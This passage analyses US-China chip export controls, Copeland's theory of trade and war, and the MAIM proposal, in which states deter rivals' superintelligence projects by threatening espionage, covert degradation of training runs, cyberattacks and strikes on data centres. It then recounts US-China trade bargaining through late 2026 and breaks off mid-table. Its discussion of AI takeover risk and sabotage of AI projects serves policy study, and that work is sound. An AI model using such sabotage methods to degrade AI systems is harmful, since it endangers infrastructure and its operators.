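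The early dates also leave open how much the later controls added. Companies can ignore a government's target for domestic chips as long as better foreign ones are available. When Washington stopped the sales, Chinese companies had a commercial reason to buy at home, which fits CSIS's finding that the controls drew in firms that had been less committed. State spending also shifted. The latest phase of the national chip fund targets lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and design software, according to Lind and Mastanduno. The United States and its allies have restricted both. China already wanted self-reliance, but the controls probably made its companies want it more and steered state spending toward the restricted technologies.

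### From lost trade to war

The claim that restriction can lead to war rests mainly on the work of Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia. In general, liberals hold that trade favours peace, and realists hold that dependence on trade can cause war. According to an H-Diplo roundtable on his book *Economic Interdependence and War*, Copeland finds both claims plausible and argues that the outcome depends on what a state's leaders expect of future trade and investment.

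Copeland (2022) explains in *When Trade Leads to War* that trade makes a state richer, and so stronger in the long run, but also vulnerable to an embargo. Leaders who expect trade to continue accept this vulnerability and act cautiously, because aggression could end that trade. But if they expect to lose access to important goods or markets, they foresee economic and then military decline, and aggressive steps that once seemed too risky may look better than waiting.

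Suppose peace is worth 100 to a dependent state if trade continues but only 20 if others cut it off, and war is worth 40. The state does better by keeping the peace as long as it puts the chance of a cutoff below 75 percent. Above that, war looks better, even though the state's prospects in a war have not improved.

Copeland's leading case is Japan. From 1880 to 1930 it let itself become dependent on foreign trade because it expected the trade to last. In the 1930s France, Britain and the United States retreated into more closed economic blocs, and Japan tried to tighten its control over commerce with its neighbours. That effort made it look more aggressive and gave Britain and the United States new grounds for restricting its imports. The American oil embargo of 1941 then convinced Japanese leaders that decline was certain unless they acted, and they went to war that December. ChinaTalk's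 *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII* calls this sense that time is running out "temporal claustrophobia".

Copeland thought China could reach a similar point over Taiwan, which then supplied more than 90 percent of China's high-tech chips. In June 2022 a prominent Chinese economist had said that China should invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Copeland advised the Biden administration to assure Beijing that it would keep receiving chips from Taiwan, even if it could not buy the Dutch machines that make them. Pottinger recommends a similar mix, but he wants Beijing to fear losing the chips if it attacks, while Copeland wants it to be confident that they will keep coming if it does not attack.

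Less than two months after Copeland's article appeared, the October 2022 export controls cut China off from the most advanced AI chips, including those made in Taiwan. China has not attacked the island since. This counts against any claim that losing the best chips is enough to cause a war, but it is a weak test of the theory. China kept most of its other trade, so its leaders had less reason to despair than Japan's did in 1941. It is also hard to observe whether leaders have become more willing to take risks before a crisis occurs.

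### Where the comparison with Japan holds and fails

China today resembles Japan in that it relies on imports that a rival can restrict, and their most important source is close by. China's efforts to become more secure can also give the rival new reasons to impose restrictions.

The comparison is weakest on what a war could win. Japan could use oil from captured wells. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that chip factories depend on a supply chain no single country can reproduce, with design software from the United States and lithography machines from the Netherlands and Japan. An occupier would probably lose access to all of these. Copeland adds that an invasion might destroy the factories and would bring sanctions that could devastate China's economy. He thinks Beijing already takes this into account. When it retaliated for Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August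 2022, it held military exercises and restricted the island's agricultural exports, but did not restrict the chip trade.

The two embargoes also put different pressure on their targets. A navy burns its oil, so an oil embargo sets a date after which the navy cannot fight. Chips stay usable, so China would fall behind gradually, with no such deadline.

These differences make it unlikely that China would invade to acquire the factories, but they would matter less if its aim were to hurt a rival. Nvidia also relies on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a war that stopped them would damage the American AI industry. The less China receives from those factories, the less it loses if they close, so the controls may weaken one of its reasons not to attack, even if they never give it a motive to conquer Taiwan.

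The claim that restriction breeds substitutes also weakens the claim that it leads to war. If restriction leads China to make good chips of its own, China will depend less on Taiwan's and, on Copeland's theory, have less reason to fight over them. The danger of war should be greatest while China is cut off and its own chips are still poor. But a self-sufficient China would also have less to lose from sanctions. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* describes a similar problem on both sides, because each is reducing the dependence that has restrained it.

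The United States can also be the dependent state. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman describe the June 2025 deal with China as the start of a period in which others do to the United States what it has done to them. In the podcast *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War*, Copeland says that if the United States expected to lose access to raw materials, it might become more aggressive in securing them.

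## The view that threats of sabotage can deter a race to superintelligence

Copeland's theory, in which a state fights because it expects to decline, also applies to AI itself. A government may decide to act first if it believes a rival is about to build AI so powerful that nobody could resist it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. No state dares to bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers.

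The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it sabotages a rival's project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

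### Why a rival's lead might threaten survival

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that built it and lost control would endanger every country. If the rival kept control, it might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, for instance by learning to find every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, so that other states could no longer deter it.

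They think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and each generation designs the next. A recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one country is six months ahead, and a recursion makes its research ten times as fast. Over the next six months it makes five years' worth of progress at the old pace while its rival makes six months' worth, so its lead grows from six months to five years.

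In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that such a gap would open. They note that capabilities had advanced at a manageable pace since 2022, with China only about six months behind. They add that China could probably steal a leading American model, and that nuclear powers could protect their arsenals well enough to keep deterring an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would break this gradual pattern, and that governments can't stake their security on the hope that it never happens.

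Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, say it is unclear whether AI could ever give one state a decisive advantage, but note that a rival's fear of one may be enough to start a conflict. MAIM therefore depends on what governments believe, and they would have to believe strongly that AI could give a rival such an advantage. A government that thought this was only possible would have reason to spy on its rivals, but much less reason to bomb them.

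### The escalation ladder and the measures to steady it

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, from the least to the most severe:

1. espionage against the rival's AI developers
2. covert sabotage that degrades a model or slows its training
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. physical strikes on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

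They think that physical strikes are probably unnecessary and that a state could not protect a large project for long. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage it during construction.

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union kept themselves vulnerable by limiting defences that might have tempted one of them to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. They would also have governments explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, develop cyberattacks as an alternative to missiles, and put large data centres far from cities. Inspections would separate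 dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems might one day carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets. The two sides could also build joint off-switches.

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the proposal does not make clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that it is both. They predict that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects anyway, and recommend the other measures to make this less chaotic. They hope the standoff would hold for some years, until governments could reach an agreement they could verify.

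### Deterring a project and stopping one

A threat to sabotage a rival's attempt at recursive AI self-improvement can deter only until the attempt begins. After that, the threat must compel the rival to stop, with a deadline that falls before the project is too advanced for sabotage to matter. A demand that a rival admit inspectors is compellence from the start.

The ladder is also meant to work as compellence, because each step does some harm and threatens more. But sabotage can compel a target to stop only if the target knows that it is being attacked and what the attacker wants. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage that some sabotage would look like the ordinary faults of a training run. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM does not depend on the target knowing who attacked. That is true of denial, because sabotage can ruin a project whether or not the target knows who did it.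 But they also write that early steps up the ladder can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, and a government will not get that signal if its engineers blame a software fault.

A more basic objection comes from *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote it, a state that halts its programme loses essentially what it would lose in an attack. This makes D equal to H in the compliance condition, D < (p − q) × H. If the programme is worth 100 to the state, D and H are both 100. Unless sabotage is certain after refusal and impossible after compliance, the right side is then less than 100, and the state does better to continue and risk sabotage.

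Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states need not demand a complete halt and could limit the threat to the riskiest methods, above all recursion. Suppose recursion accounts for only 30 of the programme's value of 100, while sabotage would still destroy the whole programme. With p at 0.7 and q at 0.1, the right side is 60, which exceeds 30, so the state complies. If recursion accounts for 80, the state refuses. The reply is therefore more persuasive for a government that fears losing control of a recursion or expects little from it than for one that sees recursion as the way to win, which is the government it is most important for MAIM to stop.

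In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to advanced AI development, tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. These cover red lines, the deterring state's capability and will, the size of the threatened harm, and how much the target responds to costs and benefits. None covers assurance, which Schelling thought as necessary as the threat, although the essay mentions assurances as a subject for later research.

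### A line that both sides can recognise

Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research on their own. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, so an error would leave no time to recover. Because AI is taking over research work gradually, a state could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after its main training. Wildeford and Delaney add that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch.

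Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the worry that a recursion might take only days or weeks by saying that most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that use words such as "reasonable" also influence behaviour without an exact threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja accept, however, that a threat triggered by "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, would be too vague to influence anyone.

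The comparison with the power grid is weak. An attacker knows that cutting off a country's electricity is an attack, even if it cannot predict the response. A company that automates another tenth of its research may not think it is crossing a red line, and its government may not know about the change. The lack of attacks on the grid is also poor evidence that the threat of retaliation prevented them, since rivals may have had no reason to attack.

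MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could see a breach more easily, but the demand would be much larger, because governments would be giving up advanced AI and not only recursion. Companies have already built many large data centres. A limit below their present size would be compellence from the start, because governments would have to close or shrink them.

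In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, describes how such a limit might work. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would let developers evade the limit. People could go on using existing models. But Barnett warns that governments may lose this option as chips spread, developers need less compute for a given result, and companies automate their research. Nobody knows when it will be too late, so he wants governments to start tracking chips and to keep chip production concentrated while they can. These steps would also help MAIM, since a state can enforce a limit only if it can detect violations.

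### Seeing a breach in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the proposal's critical weakness is observation, because spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. American officials said DeepSeek had surprised them in January 2025 with a strong model built comparatively cheaply. Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many companies and sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than they could report it. Spying brings its own danger, because information about a rival's progress can also help the spy's own country catch up.

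Arnold thinks China probably has the easier task, since American AI companies have been careless about security. Chinese companies publish more of their models, but their laboratories are harder to infiltrate. If he is right, China could make better-informed threats than the United States, and MAIM would deter the United States more than China.

An intelligence service can fail to notice a dangerous project, or mistake a harmless one for a threat. Suppose 5 of 100 large AI projects are attempts at recursion, and a service correctly flags 90 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the others. It would raise about 14 alarms, 9 or 10 of them false, so a state that acted on every alarm would mostly sabotage harmless projects.

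Missed breaches lower p, the chance of sabotage after refusal, and false alarms raise q, the chance of sabotage after compliance, so both weaken the target's reason to comply. If the threatening state acts on every alarm, the figures above give a p of 0.9 and a q of 0.1, a difference of 0.8. If the service caught only 60 percent of breaches and wrongly flagged 30 percent of harmless projects, the difference would shrink to 0.3, and the state would have to threaten much greater harm to have the same effect.

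Fear of missing a breach can also push both sides to act early. Each may decide to attack first because it expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem and that MAIM's inspections and agreed steps would reduce it. This is partly right, because a false alarm that leads to a warning does much less damage than one that leads to a missile strike. But escalating gradually takes time, and Arnold worries that there may not be enough of it.

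Inspections would help most, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it can't see, and it needs inspections to see one. The state could instead threaten something else that its rival values, which MIRI describes as blackmail. Barnett finds a more hopeful precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But both governments wanted those treaties, and a state that admits inspectors under threat may try to mislead them.

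### Whether sabotage would stop a project

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, because developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, is the model for much of this thinking, but it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about an AI race, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed both programmes but did not stop them. MIRI admits that this is a small sample. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere.

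Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is still useful because it gives rivals time to negotiate and makes a state that tries to protect its project spend money on defences instead of research. They also note that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years.

The delay a saboteur needs depends on what it fears. A state that is six months behind and fears domination can catch up by delaying its rival six months, and it can try again later. If a state fears that any country might lose control of superintelligence, a delay only postpones the danger. MIRI is mainly worried about loss of control, which helps to explain why it rates sabotage so poorly.

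### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The United States and Israel had already begun a military campaign against Iran. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider. Banks, payment companies and a delivery service reported disruptions.

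AWS divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers can survive the loss of one. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the early disruption as localised and limited, but a second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took that whole region offline. On 15 September AWS said that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). Most customers had moved elsewhere by then.

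The attacks support part of the case for MAIM. They show that a country with drones can disable large computing sites for more than six months, and that backup systems designed for accidents may not withstand several strikes at once. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* notes that the damaged sites were cloud facilities, and that AI data centres tend to be far larger and so easier to hit. AI data centres also cost an estimated $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity.

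But Iran's attacks did not stop anyone from training an advanced model. AWS customers could move to spare capacity in other countries. A developer that lost a large training site would find it harder to replace so many linked chips at once, although it could resume training if it had saved a copy of its model elsewhere. The attacks show that a state can destroy computing capacity, but not how long this would delay a leading AI project.

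These attacks are also poor evidence about deterrence. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. Iran was already at war and was not enforcing any limit on AI. It is also hard to infer from the attack whether China would strike a data centre in the United States, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The effect on investment is closer to deterrence. That spring, the Revolutionary Guards threatened Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia, accusing them of contributing to the attacks on Iran. By September OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a planned data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi, though The Wall Street Journal does not establish that the attacks were the reason. Emirati officials had suggested putting data centres underground or drone defences beside them. But Amazon and Microsoft were still going ahead with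 sites in Saudi Arabia.

### The will to attack

An attack on a data centre could start a war, so a threat to attack one may not be credible. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. The 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than some risk of nuclear war.

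Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI companies or prepare cyberattacks against them. This makes the lower steps of the ladder believable, but agencies can prepare an attack without authority to carry it out. Barnett reasons that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also enforce a limit on others. That argument doesn't apply to leaders who keep racing because they fear their rival will win.

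RAND's analysts call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call them self-defence against a bid for total power. A threat can be both coercive and an act of self-defence, and the target may resist it even if it is justified.

The United States could also try to deter the sabotage itself. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what would do most for AI security, and a national AI deterrence strategy was among the ten most important items. The strategy would set out how the US government might respond, such as through economic sanctions or diplomatic measures, if a foreign state stole model weights or attacked American AI infrastructure. A detailed, largely classified internal policy would guide officials, and a shorter, vaguer public declaration would warn other governments.

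Gekker and colleagues argue that the United States invites attack because private companies own most of the valuable systems and the government has not said what it would do to protect them. They also note that the government can usually work out who is behind a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public. They warn that a declaration naming certain assets as strategic could show attackers that those assets are valuable and vulnerable.

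Such a policy would work against MAIM, because the more convincingly Washington promised to punish sabotage, the less China could rely on sabotage to hold back an American project. Wildeford and Delaney describe a bolder version, in which the United States commits to massive retaliation, hardens its data centres and hides its projects' progress. They call this risky, though not clearly riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

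Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as evidence of hostile intent. But some protection has an innocent purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to be secure against terrorists, though not against the most capable states. A rival may struggle to distinguish this protection from preparation for a bid for dominance.

### Whether restraint would be spared

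A government that believes the threat and holds back still needs to know that others won't sabotage its ordinary AI projects, and that the state making the threat won't race ahead. Inspections could address the first worry by showing which projects are harmless. Only restraint by both sides can address the second, and Barnett thinks almost any lasting restraint requires international verification.

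The leading state could instead try to convince its rivals that they don't need to sabotage its AI projects. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might persuade its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if its AI made it able to. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss such promises because they think states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence. Patell and Guest agree that the promise would be hard to believe if everyone were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power. A penalty that seems large today, such as damage to America's reputation, might be trivial compared with what it could gain by breaking its word. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders take office and gaining power may change the current ones.

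The first reason is an extreme form of the commitment problem. Patell and Guest answer that adversaries will probably be less certain, since they may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will obtain one, or that it would use one to destroy them. A modest assurance could then be enough to keep them from starting a war. The options include public commitments that would be damaging to break, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, and steps that would make an attack on others' survival difficult or impossible. Some of the stronger measures depend on technology that does not exist yet.

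Assurance becomes harder to give once a dangerous model exists. Barnett explains that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. Training also leaves many copies of the model's weights on different machines, and nobody has found a way to verify that a developer has deleted them all. A state that stopped its project and destroyed the model could not prove that no copies remained. Its rivals would have reason to keep pressuring it, and expecting this would give the state less reason to comply. A threat made before training begins avoids this problem because the state has no model to delete.

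## Who gave way between the United States and China in 2025 and 2026

Sabotaging a rival's AI project is still mostly a proposal, but the United States and China have repeatedly threatened to cut off each other's supplies. Which country gave way in 2025 and 2026 depends partly on when one starts counting.

### Rare earths for design software

In April 2025, after President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on much of the world, China placed export controls on seven rare earths, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The controls required exporters to get licences. Licensing can hurt buyers almost as much as a ban, but it is easier to reverse and to deny because officials can slow or speed up shipments without announcing a change of policy.

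American tariffs on some Chinese goods reached 145 percent in the spring of 2025, according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026). In May the two governments agreed to cut most of the new tariffs, but Washington soon complained that rare earths were still arriving too slowly.

Late that month BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip-design software, that they needed licences to sell to China. Washington demanded that Beijing license more rare-earth exports. Beijing agreed in June, and Washington lifted the software curbs in early July. According to CSIS, Washington also let Nvidia sell the H20 again and at least implied that it would add no further controls.

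This was an even trade if measured from late May, since each side restored a supply that the other needed, but it favoured China if measured from March. By July Chinese companies could again buy the software and chips they had been able to buy in March, while American companies needed Chinese licences that they had not needed before. The United States kept some of its new tariffs but gave up most of the export controls it had added that spring, whereas China kept its new licensing system.

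### From the affiliates rule to Busan

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its Entity List. This affiliates rule closed an obvious gap that had let listed companies buy through subsidiaries. It was denial, because BIS demanded nothing of the Chinese government. But it covered a great many companies at once, less than three months after Washington had implied that it would add no new controls.

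China answered on 9 October with six announcements. According to Clark Hill's *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls*, they would have tightened licensing for rare earths, magnet materials, lithium-battery inputs and superhard materials, such as the synthetic diamond used in cutting tools. One would have extended China's controls to some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover some foreign-made goods that use American technology. It also provided for case-by-case review of exports used to make advanced chips. Most of these rules were to start in November or December, which gave Washington a few weeks to respond.

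The next day Trump threatened to impose an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "critical software" from 1 November. This compellent threat set an explicit deadline, which Sechser found to be rare among military threats. Neither measure took effect. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule and lowered some tariffs, while China suspended the October rules and agreed to buy more soybeans and other farm goods.

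Washington gave up more on export controls. It paused the affiliates rule, which was already in force, while most of the Chinese rules had not taken effect and Trump's measures were only threats. Camba (2026) argues in *The Burn and the Choke*, an article for War on the Rocks, that the United States has the stronger position, but accepts that Beijing won the pause by threatening American industry and defence.

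After Busan, Beijing also suspended a ban that was already in force on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment. It had imposed the ban in December 2024, apparently in retaliation for new American chip controls, which Washington kept. The truce therefore reversed the newest American restriction but left the older ones in place, and those matter more to China's supply of advanced chips.

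### What China suspended, and until when

China's Ministry of Commerce and customs administration issued *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* on 7 November 2025, suspending the six October announcements until 10 November 2026. The ministry's *商务部公告2025年第72号*, dated 9 November, suspended the second article of the December 2024 order until 27 November 2026.

Under that article, officials should in principle refuse licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials bound for the United States, and review graphite exports more strictly. According to UDN's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月* (2026), exporters still need ordinary licences during the suspension but are much more likely to get them. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order's ban on exports to American military users stayed in force. The rare-earth licensing of April 2025 also stayed in force, as The Northern Miner had expected in *China lifts export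 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*.

The ban on the three metals will return on 28 January 2027 unless the ministry extends the suspension again. A ministry notice dated 23 November 2026, reproduced in Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026), suspends the ban from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* gives November 2027 as the earliest return date, but the ministry's notices show that this is wrong.

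### Three summits and a two-month extension

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the first two meetings produced a Board of Trade, a similar arrangement for investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. None of this settled the dispute over chips or rare earths.

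After the May summit, the United States postponed a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, the news agency MercoPress reports. Trump called such sales "a very good negotiating tool". Xi wanted the sales to stop permanently. The postponement gave him part of that, and Washington could still reverse it.

Washington also added pressure. The Supreme Court had struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs, so he lost a threat he had used against China, and Beijing did not have to concede anything in return. His administration began to replace them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation first, making such tariffs slower to impose but harder to challenge in court. In July it announced a 12.5 percent tariff on Chinese goods over forced labour. Beijing condemned the tariff but held off on retaliation (Xu, 2026, *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*).

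The evening before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng extended the truce's expiry date from 10 November to 10 January 2027. The summit brought no progress on chips, rare earths or farm purchases. Rao (2026), in *Washington and Beijing extend trade truce despite simmering tensions*, had reported low expectations.

By November each government was complaining that the other was not keeping to the deal. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. American officials said rare-earth magnets were arriving more slowly and in smaller quantities than they had expected. On 6 November Bessent told He that China must carry out its Busan commitments immediately and in full.

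UDN cites media reports of a think-tank estimate that China's rare-earth exports to the United States fell by 75 percent in the year after Busan. That would be a serious breach, but the figure is third-hand, and UDN does not explain how it was calculated. Exports could also have fallen because American buyers had built up stocks or found other suppliers.

### The rule of 16 November

Ten days after Bessent's call, BIS released its rule on remote access. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Its main provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide large amounts of compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. The same requirement applies for companies from Macau and countries under an American arms embargo.

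Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Training a leading model may take at least 10,000 chips, so the rule allows small projects but not training on that scale. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

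The rule also covers data centres that already have their chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that operators above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Chip suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has Chinese customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A licence is also needed if someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

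Most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence too, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted. Certain parties with American ties are exempt. Holland & Knight add that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies. BIS may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, such as by restricting their exports to the United States or adding licence requirements. So although the rule mostly denies chips to China, it also threatens those countries with penalties.

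The denial is incomplete because Chinese companies can still rent chips in data centres inside the United States, and can use data centres in other countries for content recommendation systems. This preserves some American leverage, since Washington can cut off a Chinese customer more easily after the customer moves from a Malaysian data centre to an American one.

Washington says the rule closes a loophole, while Beijing sees it as a new restriction. The difference matters because the tacit bargain was about new restrictions. BIS now maintains that such rentals had been illegal since October 2023, when it barred shipments to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules this claim, since the 2023 rule did not say that it covered rented computing. BIS had previously advised the opposite. If an agency can reinterpret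 an old rule this way, its promise not to issue new ones is less reassuring.

### Beijing's threat of countermeasures

On 17 November China's commerce ministry asked Washington to return to consultation and said it would take countermeasures if the United States "insist on going its own way" (English version in Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). This is a compellent threat because the rule was already public, and Washington would have to withdraw or soften it to avoid the countermeasures.

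The threat had no deadline, and the ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be or how much Washington had to change. This made it easier for either side to back away. Washington could grant generous licences or enforce the rule loosely without repealing it, and Beijing could describe almost any talks as consultation. The vagueness also gave American officials little reason to act quickly.

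Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and send more business to Chinese chipmakers. On 17 November, shares in two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, fell by more than 6 percent, while shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose as much as 9 percent.

At the Shenzhen meeting two days later, Trump and Xi were friendly in public, and the rule stayed in place. China said there would be an action plan for "strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI. The early accounts gave no start date for the $30 billion of tariff cuts.

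Beijing's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was then about to expire, and Beijing could have retaliated by letting the ban return. Instead, the ministry, which had already extended the suspension of the October rare-earth rules to 10 January, extended this one by two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, told VOA that this was an extension of the suspension, "not an elimination of China's export-control regime".

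This does not prove that the threat of countermeasures was a bluff. BIS is taking comments on its rule until 18 January, and existing operators have until 17 February to get licences. China can therefore wait to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule and still reimpose its ban before the rule's main effects begin.

### New tariffs and robot controls

On 25 November the United States proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity and warned that the rate could double to 40 percent if trade talks broke down. Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat* quotes Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, as saying that Washington is using the prospect of higher tariffs to secure minerals and farm purchases. An unnamed official said the higher rate could apply if China did not comply with the previous year's deal,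 but Washington has not said exactly what would trigger it.

The 20 percent rate is within what China had indicated it would accept. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026), the proposal exempts the goods in the $30 billion arrangement, which China wants to start soon. The commerce ministry reserved the right to respond but announced no retaliation.

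On 30 November China announced new export controls on humanoid robots and related technology. Exporters will need licences from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the controls as a tit-for-tat response to American restrictions on foreign robots in July. They do not look like the threatened response to the chip rule. The ministry cited national security, and the controls may hurt China's robot makers, which shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026. Shares in Unitree, one of the largest makers, fell by as much as 9.2 percent.

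Trump and Xi have another chance to settle the dispute at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump said Xi would attend. The table shows the state of the exchange in early December.

| Date | Pressure or threat | Demand | Response | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths | Lower the new tariffs (implied) | Both sides cut tariffs in May | United States drops most of the new tariffs; China keeps licensing |
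| May 2025 | United States restricts design software and other goods | License more rare-earth exports | China agrees in June | China issues licences; United States lifts the curbs and allows H20 sales |
| 29 September 2025 | United States issues the affiliates rule | None | China announces wider controls | None |
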